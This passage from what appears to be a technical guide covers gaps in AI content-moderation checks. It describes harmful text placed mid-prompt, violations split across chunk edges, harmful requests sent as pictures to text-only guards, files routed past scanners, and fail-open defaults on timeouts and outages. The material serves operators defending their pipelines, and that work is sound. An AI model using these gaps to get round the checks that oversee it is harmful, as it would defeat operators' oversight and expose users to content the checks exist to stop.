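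Chen and colleagues found that guard models detected harmful passages better at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. The gap grew from about 7 points in 256-word prompts to 31 in 16,384-word prompts. At 32,768 words, passages at the end lost much of their advantage, perhaps because the text no longer fitted in some models' context windows. In AI answers, the models detected harmful passages best at the beginning, whatever the length.

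Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Safety Reconstructed*. Several guard models in their test did worse when the harmful part came early and a lot of filler followed. They attribute this to most guard models reading from left to right and giving a verdict at the end. Their own model, which can use the text on both sides of each word, was much less sensitive to position.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks, since listing harmful sentences is different from giving one verdict on a whole text. The guard models in the Chen study also differed. Two detected harmful passages nearly as reliably in the middle of a text as at the ends, while two others missed almost all of them in texts of 8,000 words or more, regardless of position. An operator therefore can't use one guard model's results to decide which part of a long text another can safely skip.

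## Text checked in pieces: overlapping windows and streamed output

When a moderation system checks a long text in pieces, a violation may be split across two of them, so that neither contains all of it. Each extra piece adds a chance of a false alarm. Both problems also affect streamed answers, which a chatbot displays while the model is still writing them.

### The coverage rule

Suppose a check reads windows of W tokens, each starting S tokens after the previous one. If the stride S equals W, the windows sit end to end. If S is smaller, neighbouring windows overlap by W − S tokens.

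Take any passage and find the last window that starts at or before the passage's first token. A new window starts every S tokens, so at most S − 1 tokens of that window come before the passage. This leaves room for at least W − (S − 1) tokens, which gives the rule:

longest passage certain to fit inside one window = W − S + 1

This is the overlap plus one token. A text of N tokens, where N is larger than W, needs

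windows = (N − W) / S, rounded up, + 1

Suppose the customer's email thread has 10,000 tokens and the guard model reads 512 at a time. With a stride of 256, the check needs one window for the first 512 tokens and 38 more for the rest, since (10,000 − 512) / 256 is 37.06, which rounds up to 38. Every passage of up to 257 tokens, or about half a page, then lies wholly inside at least one of these 39 windows. Without overlap, 20 windows are enough, but only a single token is guaranteed to lie wholly inside one, so even a two-word threat could be split between two windows.

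W counts only the tokens available for the text. If the guard model uses two of its 512 tokens as start and end markers, the guaranteed passage length at a stride of 256 drops to 255 tokens. The rule ensures that the guard model receives the whole passage, but the model may still miss the violation.

Overlap doesn't always need extra requests. Inworld's service accepts 16 chunks per request, five more than a text of the maximum size needs. Using all 16, each 3,072 bytes long and starting 1,980 bytes apart, would keep every passage of up to 1,093 bytes (roughly 180 English words) whole in at least one chunk. The program has to cut between characters, because a cut at an arbitrary byte could split a Russian or Chinese character.

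### How false alarms add up

The simplest way to reach a verdict on the whole text is to flag it if any window is flagged. If each window of a harmless text has a false-positive rate p, and the errors are independent, then with n windows

share of harmless texts flagged = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the 10,000-token thread, with a false-positive rate of 0.5% per window:

| Stride | Windows | Longest passage certain to fit | Harmless texts flagged |
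|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (no overlap) | 20 | 1 token | About 10% |
| 256 | 39 | 257 tokens | About 18% |
| 128 | 76 | 385 tokens | About 32% |

A guard model that wrongly flags one short message in 200 could wrongly flag about 18% of threads that are 39 windows long, if the errors in each window were independent. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because windows from the same text share a subject and a style, and overlapping windows share words. The model might wrongly flag ten windows of a veterinary report and none in most other documents. Depending on how strongly the errors cluster, the true share of threads flagged can be anywhere from 0.5% to 19.5%, so 18% is close to the worst case.

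To keep false alarms at 0.5% per text under the independence assumption, the check could wrongly flag only about one window in 7,800. That would require a much higher threshold, which would make the check miss more violations. A better way to choose the threshold is to measure false alarms on whole texts of realistic length. *Gate AI* (2026), a paper on a security filter for language models, describes a design that applies one threshold to the highest score among a prompt's chunks. However, every prompt in the paper's test fitted into a single chunk, so the results don't show how well this works on long texts.

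### Other ways to combine scores

Flagging a text when any window exceeds the threshold is the same as comparing the highest window score with the threshold. Averaging the scores would produce fewer false alarms but can miss a short violation. If one of the 39 windows scores 0.98 and the others score 0.02, the average is about 0.04.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared the two approaches for detecting made-up statements in AI answers. Taking the maximum of each token feature worked better than averaging in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, although the gains averaged only about two points on a 100-point scale. On a separate set of long answers, the maximum did better in one comparison and about the same in the other. Harmful passages may be more concentrated than factual errors, which would give the maximum a larger advantage in moderation, but the experiment did not test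 this.

A compromise is to average the scores of neighbouring tokens and then take the highest average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tried this with probes of a model's internal state, after a probe using a weighted average over the whole text had raised too many alarms on long inputs. Averaging therefore doesn't always make a check more lenient, since its effect depends on how the check learned its weights.

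An operator could also require two flagged windows before flagging a text. With 39 windows and independent errors, the share of harmless texts flagged would fall from 18% to 1.6%. But independence is an especially poor assumption here, because neighbouring windows share half their text and the classifier can make the same mistake on both. The rule also breaks the coverage guarantee, since a 257-token passage may lie wholly inside only one window.

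### Meaning spread over a long text

The coverage rule applies only to contiguous passages. For example, the first page of a thread might identify "him" as a neighbour at number 14, and the ninth might include a suggestion that somebody should pay him a visit. A person who reads both may recognise a threat, but each page looks harmless on its own. No method of combining the window scores can fix this, because none of the scores reflects the connection between the pages. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Overflow* that checks that process long prompts in separate pieces can miss harmful requests that the protected model can still interpret.

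A guard model with a larger window can connect more of the text, but it is more likely to miss a short violation because the surrounding text dilutes it. Checking with both large and small windows would cover more cases than either alone, but would require more computation and probably produce more false alarms.

### Checking streamed answers before or after release

Chatbots often display an answer as the model generates it so that readers don't have to wait for the full text. The system can check each piece before displaying it, which adds a short delay. Or it can display the text immediately and check it afterwards, but then a reader may see a violation before the system stops the answer.

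Amazon Bedrock's streaming operation, `InvokeModelWithResponseStream`, can apply guardrails synchronously or asynchronously. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the guardrail scans one or more chunks before releasing them in the default synchronous mode. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock releases chunks immediately, scans them in the background and blocks later chunks if it finds a violation. It can't mask sensitive information in this mode, which makes sense because a customer may already have read a phone number by the time the scan finds it.

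Azure's default, described in Microsoft's *Content streaming*, is similar to Bedrock's. With the optional Asynchronous Filter, text appears immediately, and Microsoft promises a signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the violation. Microsoft recommends that applications remove displayed text when a late signal arrives. It also warns that its copyright commitment to customers might not cover protected material that the filter flags late.

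By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library shows the answer only after all its checks have finished. If a developer sets `stream=True`, the input checks still run first, but the output checks run while the answer is being displayed. Violating content may therefore appear briefly, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*.

When a developer enables streaming with output checks, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails also defaults to releasing text before checking it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk of 200 new tokens, plus 50 carried over from the previous chunk. With W = 250 and S = 200, only passages of up to 51 tokens are certain to fit inside one checked piece. A violation of three or four sentences could be longer than that.

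| Product and mode | Default? | Text displayed before its check finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, synchronous | Yes | None |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | No | Chunks released until the scan finds a violation |
| Azure, default streaming | Yes | None |
| Azure, Asynchronous Filter | No | Up to about 1,000 characters beyond the violation |
| OpenAI Guardrails, `stream=False` | Yes | None |
| OpenAI Guardrails, `stream=True` | No | No limit stated |
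| NeMo Guardrails, streaming enabled | Yes, once enabled | A chunk of 200 tokens |

A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "streaming" whether a product checks text before showing it. A developer who moves an application from Azure to OpenAI Guardrails and leaves streaming on would start showing text before the output checks finish.

A system that checks every piece before release can still show part of a violation. If the first half of a threatening sentence looks harmless, the system releases it and may detect the threat only when it checks the second half.

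When verdicts arrive asynchronously, it is also safer for an application to wait for the final message that closes the stream than to rely on an earlier signal. In Microsoft's sample of a harmless answer streamed from Azure, the model's "stop" signal arrives before the last filter result. An application that stopped listening at "stop" would miss that result, along with any violation near the end. Azure's stream also includes `check_offset`, the position up to which the filter has fully checked the text. The last `check_offset` in the sample is 506, although the accompanying result covers text up to position 571, so an application that waited for `check_offset` to reach the end of the text would wait forever.

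### Words cut at a chunk edge

Short chunks reduce the delay but leave less text for each check. For agents on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval between guardrail checks at 50 characters, or about eight English words. Agents don't stream their final response unless the developer enables it. AWS illustrates a three-character interval with the sentence "Hello, I am an Agent", which it splits into "Hel", "lo, ", "I am", " an", " Age" and "nt". A 50-character interval can also end in the middle of a word.

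Splitting a word or number between chunks can cause both false flags and misses. If "For assistance, call us" breaks after "ass", a profanity filter may flag the fragment. If a phone number breaks in the middle, a filter that looks for complete numbers may miss it. Carrying text over from the previous chunk prevents the miss, provided that the overlap is at least as long as the number. The system can avoid the false flag by holding back an unfinished word until the next space, but it needs a maximum waiting time or length, because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words and a web address can be very long.

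AWS does not specify whether each check of an agent's response also includes earlier chunks. If each check covers only the new chunk, a 2,000-character answer gets 40 separate checks. By the earlier formula, a false-positive rate of 0.5% per check would then flag about 18% of harmless answers of that length.

### Guard models that judge partial answers

Giving an ordinary guard model the whole answer so far, instead of only the newest chunk, preserves the context but doesn't remove the false alarms. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained four models on complete answers and tested them on the same kind of answers revealed one token at a time. The system flagged an answer once a model had judged it harmful a set number of times. The researchers chose this number, between one and ten, separately for each model.

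| Model | F1, complete answers | F1, partial answers | Harmless answers flagged, complete | Harmless answers flagged, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.4 | 93.2 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 6.7% | 36.8% |

Most of the lost accuracy came from false alarms. Three of the four models caught slightly more harmful answers in the partial test. This is to be expected when a system gets hundreds of chances to flag each answer and can't withdraw an alarm if a later sentence shows that the answer is harmless. Li and colleagues trained versions of the three Qwen models for partial text, which reduced the share of harmless answers flagged to between 2% and 4%. The largest of these models stopped harmful answers after an average of 18% of their tokens.

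A moderation system that requires more harmful verdicts before stopping an answer raises fewer false alarms but misses more violations. In Li and colleagues' tests, raising the required number increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that judges every token and raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row. The guard's average F1 was about two points lower than that of a related model that reads the complete answer.

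A rule that needs a long run of high scores can't flag a very short harmful answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that benchmarks rarely reveal this fault because they contain few such answers. Its rule stops an answer after one token with a score of at least 0.975, or two consecutive tokens with scores of at least 0.70.

The Qwen guard judges whether the text so far is already unsafe. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) instead trained a guard called StreamGuard to forecast how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. For each partial answer in the training data, they had other language models write several continuations and averaged their harm scores. StreamGuard can therefore stop an answer before any violation appears. The log may then contain only harmless words, so reviewers need to know that the alarm was a prediction.

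The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 harmful answers by the end of the first unsafe sentence, compared with 89.9% for the Qwen guard of the same size. It missed 4.9% altogether, and the Qwen guard missed 7.9%. But in 91% of the test answers, the first sentence was already unsafe. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the guards catch answers that start harmlessly and become harmful later, which are the main reason to check an answer throughout.

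*HaloGuard 2.0* reports that only 2.2% of the harmful answers in the guard's initial training data contained any harmless text before the harm began. The first version of the guard had apparently learned to judge the user's question instead of the answer. Given pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Its developers then trained it on a second set of answers, in which about half of the harmful ones began harmlessly. The average of the original and retrained models reached an F1 of 83.6 on six benchmarks, up from 72.8. An auditor can run the same kind of paired test on a product without access to its training data.

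Some guards wait for a complete sentence, which gives them more context than a single token. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each sentence in a buffer and checks it while the protected model writes the next one. It caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless answers.

Checking each chunk while the model writes the next one greatly reduces the delay. In a simulation, an average answer had 16 chunks of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Checking in parallel added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At those speeds the model took at least 62.5 milliseconds to write a chunk, so only the final check caused a wait. At 320 tokens per second, each check took longer than writing a chunk, and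 the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

Guards that judge each token can be faster still. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the guards they tested, and *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 0.37 milliseconds per token on one high-end chip checking 64 answers at once.

False-alarm rates from these benchmarks don't carry over directly to everyday use, because many of the harmless test answers deal with dangerous-sounding subjects. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes Anthropic's classifiers, including one that scores each output token and stops the answer when the score reaches a threshold. It reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate in the SentGuard tests was much higher, at 7.41%, but the policies and traffic also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which guard is better.

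### Answers that stop at a length limit

Developers usually cap the length of an answer to control costs, and a model that reaches the cap stops there, sometimes in the middle of a word. Many interfaces then give "length" instead of "stop" as the reason the output ended. The moderation check can still run on the text, but its result covers only what the model wrote before the cut.

A clean verdict on that text is often enough for the person reading the answer, since the missing part doesn't exist. But the cut occasionally changes the meaning. A shop's AI assistant might begin, "Many people think it is safe to leave an empty kettle switched on. In fact," and reach its limit. The customer then sees the myth without the correction that would have followed. A "violation found" verdict can be misleading for the same reason, if the next sentence would have been a warning or a refusal.

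An output check is more likely to make a mistake when the customer types "continue", because the model resumes in the middle of a sentence and a check that reads only the new answer lacks the beginning. The application can join the two answers before checking them, or at least carry over the end of the first, as with any other pair of chunks. If the cut falls inside a tool call, the application should ask the model for a new call, because repairing the incomplete one could produce a command that the check never read.

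A clean verdict on a short answer is also weak evidence that the rest of the answer would have been clean. In one of Yu and colleagues' benchmarks, Llama Guard 4 had flagged 37% of the harmful answers after one sentence and 60% after six. A tester who caps answers at a sentence or two to save money may therefore underestimate how often the model breaks policy.

The check's own answer can also hit a length limit. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) asked three reasoning models to rate the risk of 100 prompts, half of them harmless. With a limit of 16 tokens, each model used all of them on internal reasoning and returned 100 empty strings without an error. With 500 tokens, the models' scores perfectly separated the harmless prompts from the rest. The paper has no data on how common such tight limits are, but an operator trying to save money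 could easily set one. Software that converts an empty string to a score of 0 would pass every prompt, so the pipeline needs to record "no verdict" whenever the check's answer is empty or incomplete.

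## Blank images, silent audio and files that cannot be scanned

The text checks described so far could usually read at least part of their input. A check on a photograph, voice message or attached file may be unable to read any of it, or may find nothing in it to assess, and the system may still record an ordinary pass.

### The same request as text and as a picture

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave three guard models 100 plainly worded harmful requests, first as text and then as pictures of the same text. In the picture version, the text field contained only a fixed sentence asking the protected model to answer the question in the image.

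| Guard model | Blocked as text | Blocked as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First text-only model | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Second text-only model | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Multimodal model (text and images) | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

The text-only models cannot accept images, so the test software removed the picture before calling them. They received the same harmless sentence 100 times and gave the same verdict each time.

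A result of 0 out of 100 could also come from a check that can process pictures but classifies them badly. To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 200 harmless requests, half of them ordinary and half chosen because they sound dangerous. The text-only models blocked none of these pictures either, so they gave all 300 the same result. When the requests were given as text, the models blocked harmful ones more often than ordinary harmless ones, by 87 and 80 percentage points. The gaps between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous were 22 and 71 points, which means the first model wrongly blocked most of the dangerous-sounding requests.

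The overall refusal rate can hide this lack of coverage, because the protected model also refuses some requests by itself. With one protected model and a text-only check, the system refused 91 of the 100 picture requests, but all 91 refusals came from the model. With the multimodal check, the system refused all 100, and the check produced 99 of those refusals. A second protected model gave harmful answers to about 60% of the picture requests with or without a text-only check, and to 2% with the multimodal check. Zhang and colleagues could separate the two sources of refusals because a check returns a fixed message when it blocks a request. An auditor can also count those messages.

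Customers have ordinary reasons to send pictures of text, such as a screenshot of an error message or a photo of a letter. A shop that can only check text can use text-recognition software to extract the words and check those, but this leaves the rest of the picture unchecked.

A single product can also check some media but not others. API7's gateway AISIX checks the text messages in a live voice session but relays binary ones, which can carry raw audio, without checking them. When a customer uses the gateway to transcribe a recording, AISIX checks the transcript, according to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*.

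### Perceptual hashes of blank images

Some image checks only compare a picture with a list of known prohibited pictures. An ordinary checksum works poorly for this because saving a photo in another format changes the checksum completely. A perceptual hash is a short code calculated from how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Companies can also share these hashes without sharing the pictures. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the release of the company's image-hashing algorithm, PDQ, and described sharing hashes of terrorist propaganda with other companies.

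In MTRNord's *pdq_hasher.go*, an independent version of PDQ, the algorithm converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to a 64 × 64 grid of brightness values. It then calculates how strongly the brightness varies in each of 256 wave patterns, from broad to fine. Each result above the median becomes a 1 in the hash, and the rest become 0.

The distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256 bits on average, and PDQ's developers consider a distance of 30 or less a confident match (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, 2019). Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. After conversion to a randomly chosen format, 99.96% of the images still matched their originals. Thumbnails 32 pixels long matched much less reliably because so little detail remained.

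The brightness of a plain white or plain black image doesn't vary, so all 256 numbers should be zero. Rounding errors and compression noise can make some of the numbers slightly larger than others, and these tiny differences decide the bits. As a result, two unrelated blank images may match, and two copies of the same blank image may fail to match.

PDQ deals with this problem by returning a quality score from 0 to 100 with each hash. In MTRNord's version, the code compares every cell in the 64 × 64 grid with its neighbours:

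d = difference in brightness × 100 / 255, with any fraction dropped

quality = sum of all d, ignoring minus signs / 90, up to a maximum of 100

Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. Applying the formula to a few simple pictures gives approximately these scores:

| Picture | Sum of differences | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth fade from black to mid-grey | 0 | 0 |
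| Smooth fade from black to white | 4,000 | 44 |
| Left half black, right half white | 6,400 | 71 |

The grey fade scores 0 because each cell differs from the next by only about 2 brightness levels, and the code ignores differences below 2.55. The score measures local contrast, so a faint picture, such as a photo of a foggy street, could also get a very low score although it isn't blank.

Another independent version, haileyok's *gopdq* (2026), tells developers to discard hashes with a quality below 50. The system then can't check the picture against the list, so the picture needs a different kind of check. A program that records "no match" instead would pass the foggy street without comparing it with anything.

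The video version of PDQ has a related gap. According to PyPI's *Python bindings for Facebook VPDQ hash*, it hashes frames at regular intervals, drops those below a chosen quality and calculates

share matched = matching frames × 100 / frames left after filtering

If every frame of a video is black, no frames are left and the formula divides zero by zero. The published outline of the algorithm has no rule for this. Python would stop with an error. Many other languages would produce a "not a number" value, which fails any comparison with a threshold, so the program would report that the video doesn't match.

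Mostly blank pictures can cause false matches. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large image collection, used pHash, an older 64-bit algorithm that inspired PDQ. *MONET* grouped unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit, including a bee, a bird and a coffee mug on uniform backgrounds. Another group contained a shoe and a memory card, each centred on white. An online shop's product photos look much like these pictures, so a shop that uses such an algorithm needs a second comparison before it blocks a picture.

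### Invented words in silent audio

Many systems moderate speech by transcribing it and checking the transcript. In Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recogniser, an encoder turns the sound into numbers, and a type of language model called a decoder uses those numbers and the text so far to write the next token. When the sound contains little evidence of speech, the decoder relies mostly on what text usually looks like and writes a plausible sentence. It is bad at stopping before it has written anything, which it would have to do to return an empty transcript.

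*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short interview recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group. Because Whisper's invented text tended to change from run to run, the researchers transcribed every recording twice and reviewed by hand the transcripts that differed and had extra words. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings (1.4%) and in 312 transcripts across the two runs.

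Of these 312 transcripts, 38% contained something potentially harmful. The largest group, at 19%, involved violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. After one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about somebody killing a number of people. Invented text was more common in recordings with long stretches without speech, so it affected speakers with aphasia more often.

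The study probably undercounts invented sentences, because comparing two runs misses any that come out the same both times. The 1.4% figure is also weak evidence about silent recordings, since people were speaking in every recording studied.

More recent studies test audio that contains no speech, where the correct transcript is empty. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) defines the error rate as

hallucination rate = clips with a non-empty transcript / all clips

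By this definition, a single full stop counts as an error. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) also counted only the transcripts that contained words. These are the results for Whisper large-v3, which is still in wide use:

| Audio without speech | Clips | Transcript contains words | Transcript contains anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room noise | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
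| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

Other tests of the same model found lower rates. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% on their own set of non-speech recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result of 40.3%. The recordings differed, and settings probably matter too. Zolkepli ran the model without the step in which Whisper's software retries a doubtful transcript. That software also has thresholds for silence and repetition, but vLLM, a popular program for running models, lacks them. A company that switches to vLLM can therefore lose these safeguards without changing the model.

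Like Whisper, some other speech recognisers produce text for audio that should yield none. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and FunASR for 29.3%.

### What invented transcripts do to moderation

A customer recording a voice message for the shop might put the phone down for 20 seconds to look for a receipt. If the speech recogniser fills the silence with a violent sentence, the text check flags the customer for something they never said. People who pause often, including many with aphasia, face a higher risk of this error.

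An invented sentence in a transcript is more likely to be harmless, such as "Thank you for watching". The text check passes it, and the log shows an approved message from a customer who may have sent only music or silence. A test for blank text doesn't catch this, because the transcript isn't blank. If the protected model processes the recording directly, its input also differs from the text the check approved.

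A voice activity detector, which estimates whether a recording contains speech, can run before the recogniser and mark silent recordings as empty. A list of phrases that recognisers commonly invent is also useful, but only after the detector has found no speech. Applying it to every recording would delete "thank you" even when a customer really said it. On 4,421 clips with no detected speech, 53.6% of large-v3's transcripts exactly matched a phrase on Zolkepli's list.

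Training a recogniser to return no text for audio without speech can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, retrained partly on such audio, produced words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips. But it recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. A moderation team that chose a recogniser only for its behaviour on silence would probably pick this one, and some spoken threats would then never reach the text check.

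Zolkepli got better results by adding synthetic speech to the training data, which then included the same phrases both as inventions to avoid and as real words to transcribe. The best version wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise clips (2.4%) and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real-world recordings without speech. Its average character error rate across 58 languages also rose from about 31% to 40%, so it might do more harm than good for a service with customers in many languages.

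### Different pictures from the same file

Separate programs often prepare a file for the check and for the protected model, and they can produce different images. Resizing is the most common cause. If the check shrinks a photo of a contract to a low-resolution square, the small print may become unreadable, while the protected model receives a sharper copy and reads every clause.

Other differences come from how programs interpret the file. Many phones save a photo sideways with an instruction to rotate it, which some programs ignore. Programs may also put different colours behind a transparent image, so a black logo that is visible on white disappears on black.

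Even small differences in preparation can affect a check. Docs.rs' *Crate yume_pdq* compares hashes of the same pictures from a fast version of PDQ and from a standard library that also resizes and converts the image:

| Picture | Bits that differ, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| PDQ's official test image | 6 |
| More realistic anime image | 10 |
| Drawn anime image | 16 |
| Screenshot of a computer terminal | 26–27 |

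The match limit is 31, so the unedited screenshot already uses up most of the permitted distance. The developer attributes much of the difference to the library's extra preparation steps and to the sharp edges in drawings and screenshots. The practical effect was small in a test on 1,000 suspected images from a moderation queue. The fast version found 430 of the 436 matches the reference version found, and still flagged every image that had at least one match.

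Video adds the problem of frame sampling. If a check reads one frame every I seconds and a scene lasts D seconds, where D is shorter than I, then with random timing

chance that the check reads a frame of the scene = D / I

A check that samples one frame a second has a 40% chance of including a 0.4-second scene. If the protected model samples more often or at different moments, it may process a scene that the check never received. Sampling more frames for the check makes this less likely but takes more computation.

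A check and the model it protects can differ even more in what they read from a document. A scanned PDF may contain only images of its pages, so a check that extracts text gets an empty string, while a model that processes page images can read the whole document. Spreadsheets and presentations can contain hidden sheets, comments and speaker notes that one program extracts and another leaves out.

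As with duplicate keys in a request, the remedy is to open the file once, convert it to a standard form and send that same version to both the check and the protected model. For an image, the pipeline applies the rotation, fills in the background and sets the size before either one receives it. Conversion can lose detail that the customer needs, so the standard form has to be large enough for the protected model's task. The check may still shrink its copy, so the operator also needs to know the resolution the check uses.

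### Defaults for files that a check does not scan

Model Armor skips files and images larger than 4 MB, and a photo from a recent phone can exceed that. Google Cloud doesn't specify whether an oversized file gets the same "skipped" status as text that exceeds its limit. An operator can find out by sending a harmless photo larger than 4 MB and checking the response.

Time limits can have the same effect as size limits. The gateway LiteLLM can send attachments to Prompt Security, an outside service that scans images and documents for malicious content. LiteLLM uploads the file and then checks repeatedly for the result. The default limit for the whole process is 30 seconds, according to LiteLLM's *Prompt Security*. If time runs out, LiteLLM logs an error and forwards the original file to the model, unless developers have changed a setting to reject the request instead.

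The same integration is much stricter when the service finishes scanning and returns a cleaned version of the file. LiteLLM then rejects the request by default, because the returned content may be extracted text rather than a usable file. The default settings therefore block a document that needs a minor repair but allow one whose scan is unfinished. Each default has a reason, but an operator who has seen cleaned files blocked could easily assume that unscanned ones are blocked too.

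AISIX has a larger gap. Its Files routes, which applications use to upload and download files, run no checks, and no setting changes this. Even if an operator attaches a check and configures it to fail closed, files pass through unchecked in both directions. The usage records don't show the problem, because their fields for check results are empty. In *Guardrail Behavior*, API7 warns about the gap and advises customers to screen files before they reach the gateway.

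AISIX checks requests to start a batch job, in which a model processes many prompts together. In OpenAI's batch interface, the customer first uploads a file of prompts, and the request to start the job contains only the file's identifier. If a batch job sent through AISIX follows that design, AISIX checks the identifier but not the prompts.

The gateway takes the opposite approach to some streamed answers. On two of its routes, if a check is holding back an answer and AISIX finds nothing it can scan, it refuses the answer with the error `unscannable_body`, even if the operator has chosen to fail open.

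| System | Case | Default | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor | File or image over 4 MB | Skips the scan | Not specified |
| LiteLLM with Prompt Security | No result within 30 seconds | Forwards the original file | An error in the log |
| LiteLLM with Prompt Security | Service returns a cleaned file | Rejects the request | Error 400 |
| AISIX, Files routes | Any file | Forwards it unchecked | Empty fields for check results |
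| AISIX, two streaming routes | Nothing scannable in a held answer | Refuses the answer | `unscannable_body` |

All of these defaults come from documentation, not from tests. A buyer can't infer how a product handles files from how it handles text. Even a single gateway can fail open on one route and closed on another, as the two AISIX rows show.

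## What happens when the check gives no usable verdict

A moderation check can also fail to return a verdict on an ordinary message. The checking service may be down, or a guard model may produce output that the pipeline can't interpret. Many pipelines then treat the message as clean because their code allows only two results, clean or flagged.

### How three outcomes become two

This pseudocode shows a common way to handle a customer's message:

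```
try:
    result = check(message)
on any error:
    write the error to the log
    result = { flagged: false }

if result.flagged:
    block the message
else:
    send it to the model
```

Suppose the check flags a message from Ana, clears one from Ben and times out on one from Carla. The pipeline blocks Ana's message and sends the other two to the model. Only a line in the error log shows that the check never assessed Carla's message.

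Code can treat the third outcome as a pass even without an error handler like this one. OpenAI's interfaces for generating text can return moderation scores with the answer. If a moderation step fails, OpenAI returns an error object in place of the scores, and the model still answers normally. In JavaScript, reading `flagged` from an object without that field gives `undefined`, which an `if` statement treats as false. OpenAI's sample code avoids this by testing for an error before it reads the flag. The Java sample, which is the most careful, also stops if the result is missing, has an unexpected type or contains no flag.

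Setting the flag to true after an error also makes a failed check indistinguishable from a real verdict, in this case a violation. During an outage, the shop would tell every customer that their message broke the rules, and its violation statistics would jump.

A missing verdict has five main causes:

| Cause | Example | How it can turn into a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The check needs three seconds but the limit is one | The pipeline stops waiting and continues |
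| Service error | The checking service is down | The error handler sets the flag to false |
| Skipped filter | The text exceeds the filter's limit | The filter reports no match |
| Unknown result code | An update adds a new type of result | No rule applies to it, so the code ignores it |
| Unreadable answer | A guard model writes a paragraph instead of a label | A search for "unsafe" finds nothing |

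A program can keep the outcomes apart by requiring positive evidence for a clean verdict:

```
if result.flagged is true:
    verdict = "violation"
else if result.flagged is false and result.complete is true:
    verdict = "no violation"
else:
    verdict = "not checked"
```

Missing fields, timeouts and unfamiliar codes now produce the result "not checked". The system tests for a violation first because a violation found in part of a text still counts, even if the rest went unchecked.

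Several filters often run on the same message. The overall verdict is "violation" if any filter finds one. Otherwise it is "not checked" if any filter failed, and "no violation" only if they all finished. This is the "or" of Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic. Small failure rates add up across filters. If each of five filters fails independently on 0.1% of messages, about 0.5% of clean messages will be marked "not checked", or roughly 5,000 a day on a service that handles a million messages daily.

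### What products do when a check fails

Azure's content filter fails open: if it is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft. The response has the usual success code, but its `content_filter_results` field contains an error with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check both for this error and for the reason the answer ended. In its example of an unfiltered answer, that reason is an ordinary "length".

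The signal that an answer wasn't filtered is easy to lose. In Microsoft's example of an answer that passes the filter, the response contains no filtering details. If a gateway between Azure and the application drops fields it doesn't recognise, an unfiltered answer looks the same as one that passed.

Google's platform for running Gemini models, formerly called Vertex AI, also fails open when it uses Model Armor. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unavailable in the region, temporarily unreachable or affected by an internal error. Google Cloud warns that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses. The platform still reports permission and quota errors in blocking mode, and a request fails if its Model Armor template doesn't exist in the region. A company that exceeds its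 quota therefore sees error messages, but during an outage the chatbot appears to work normally.

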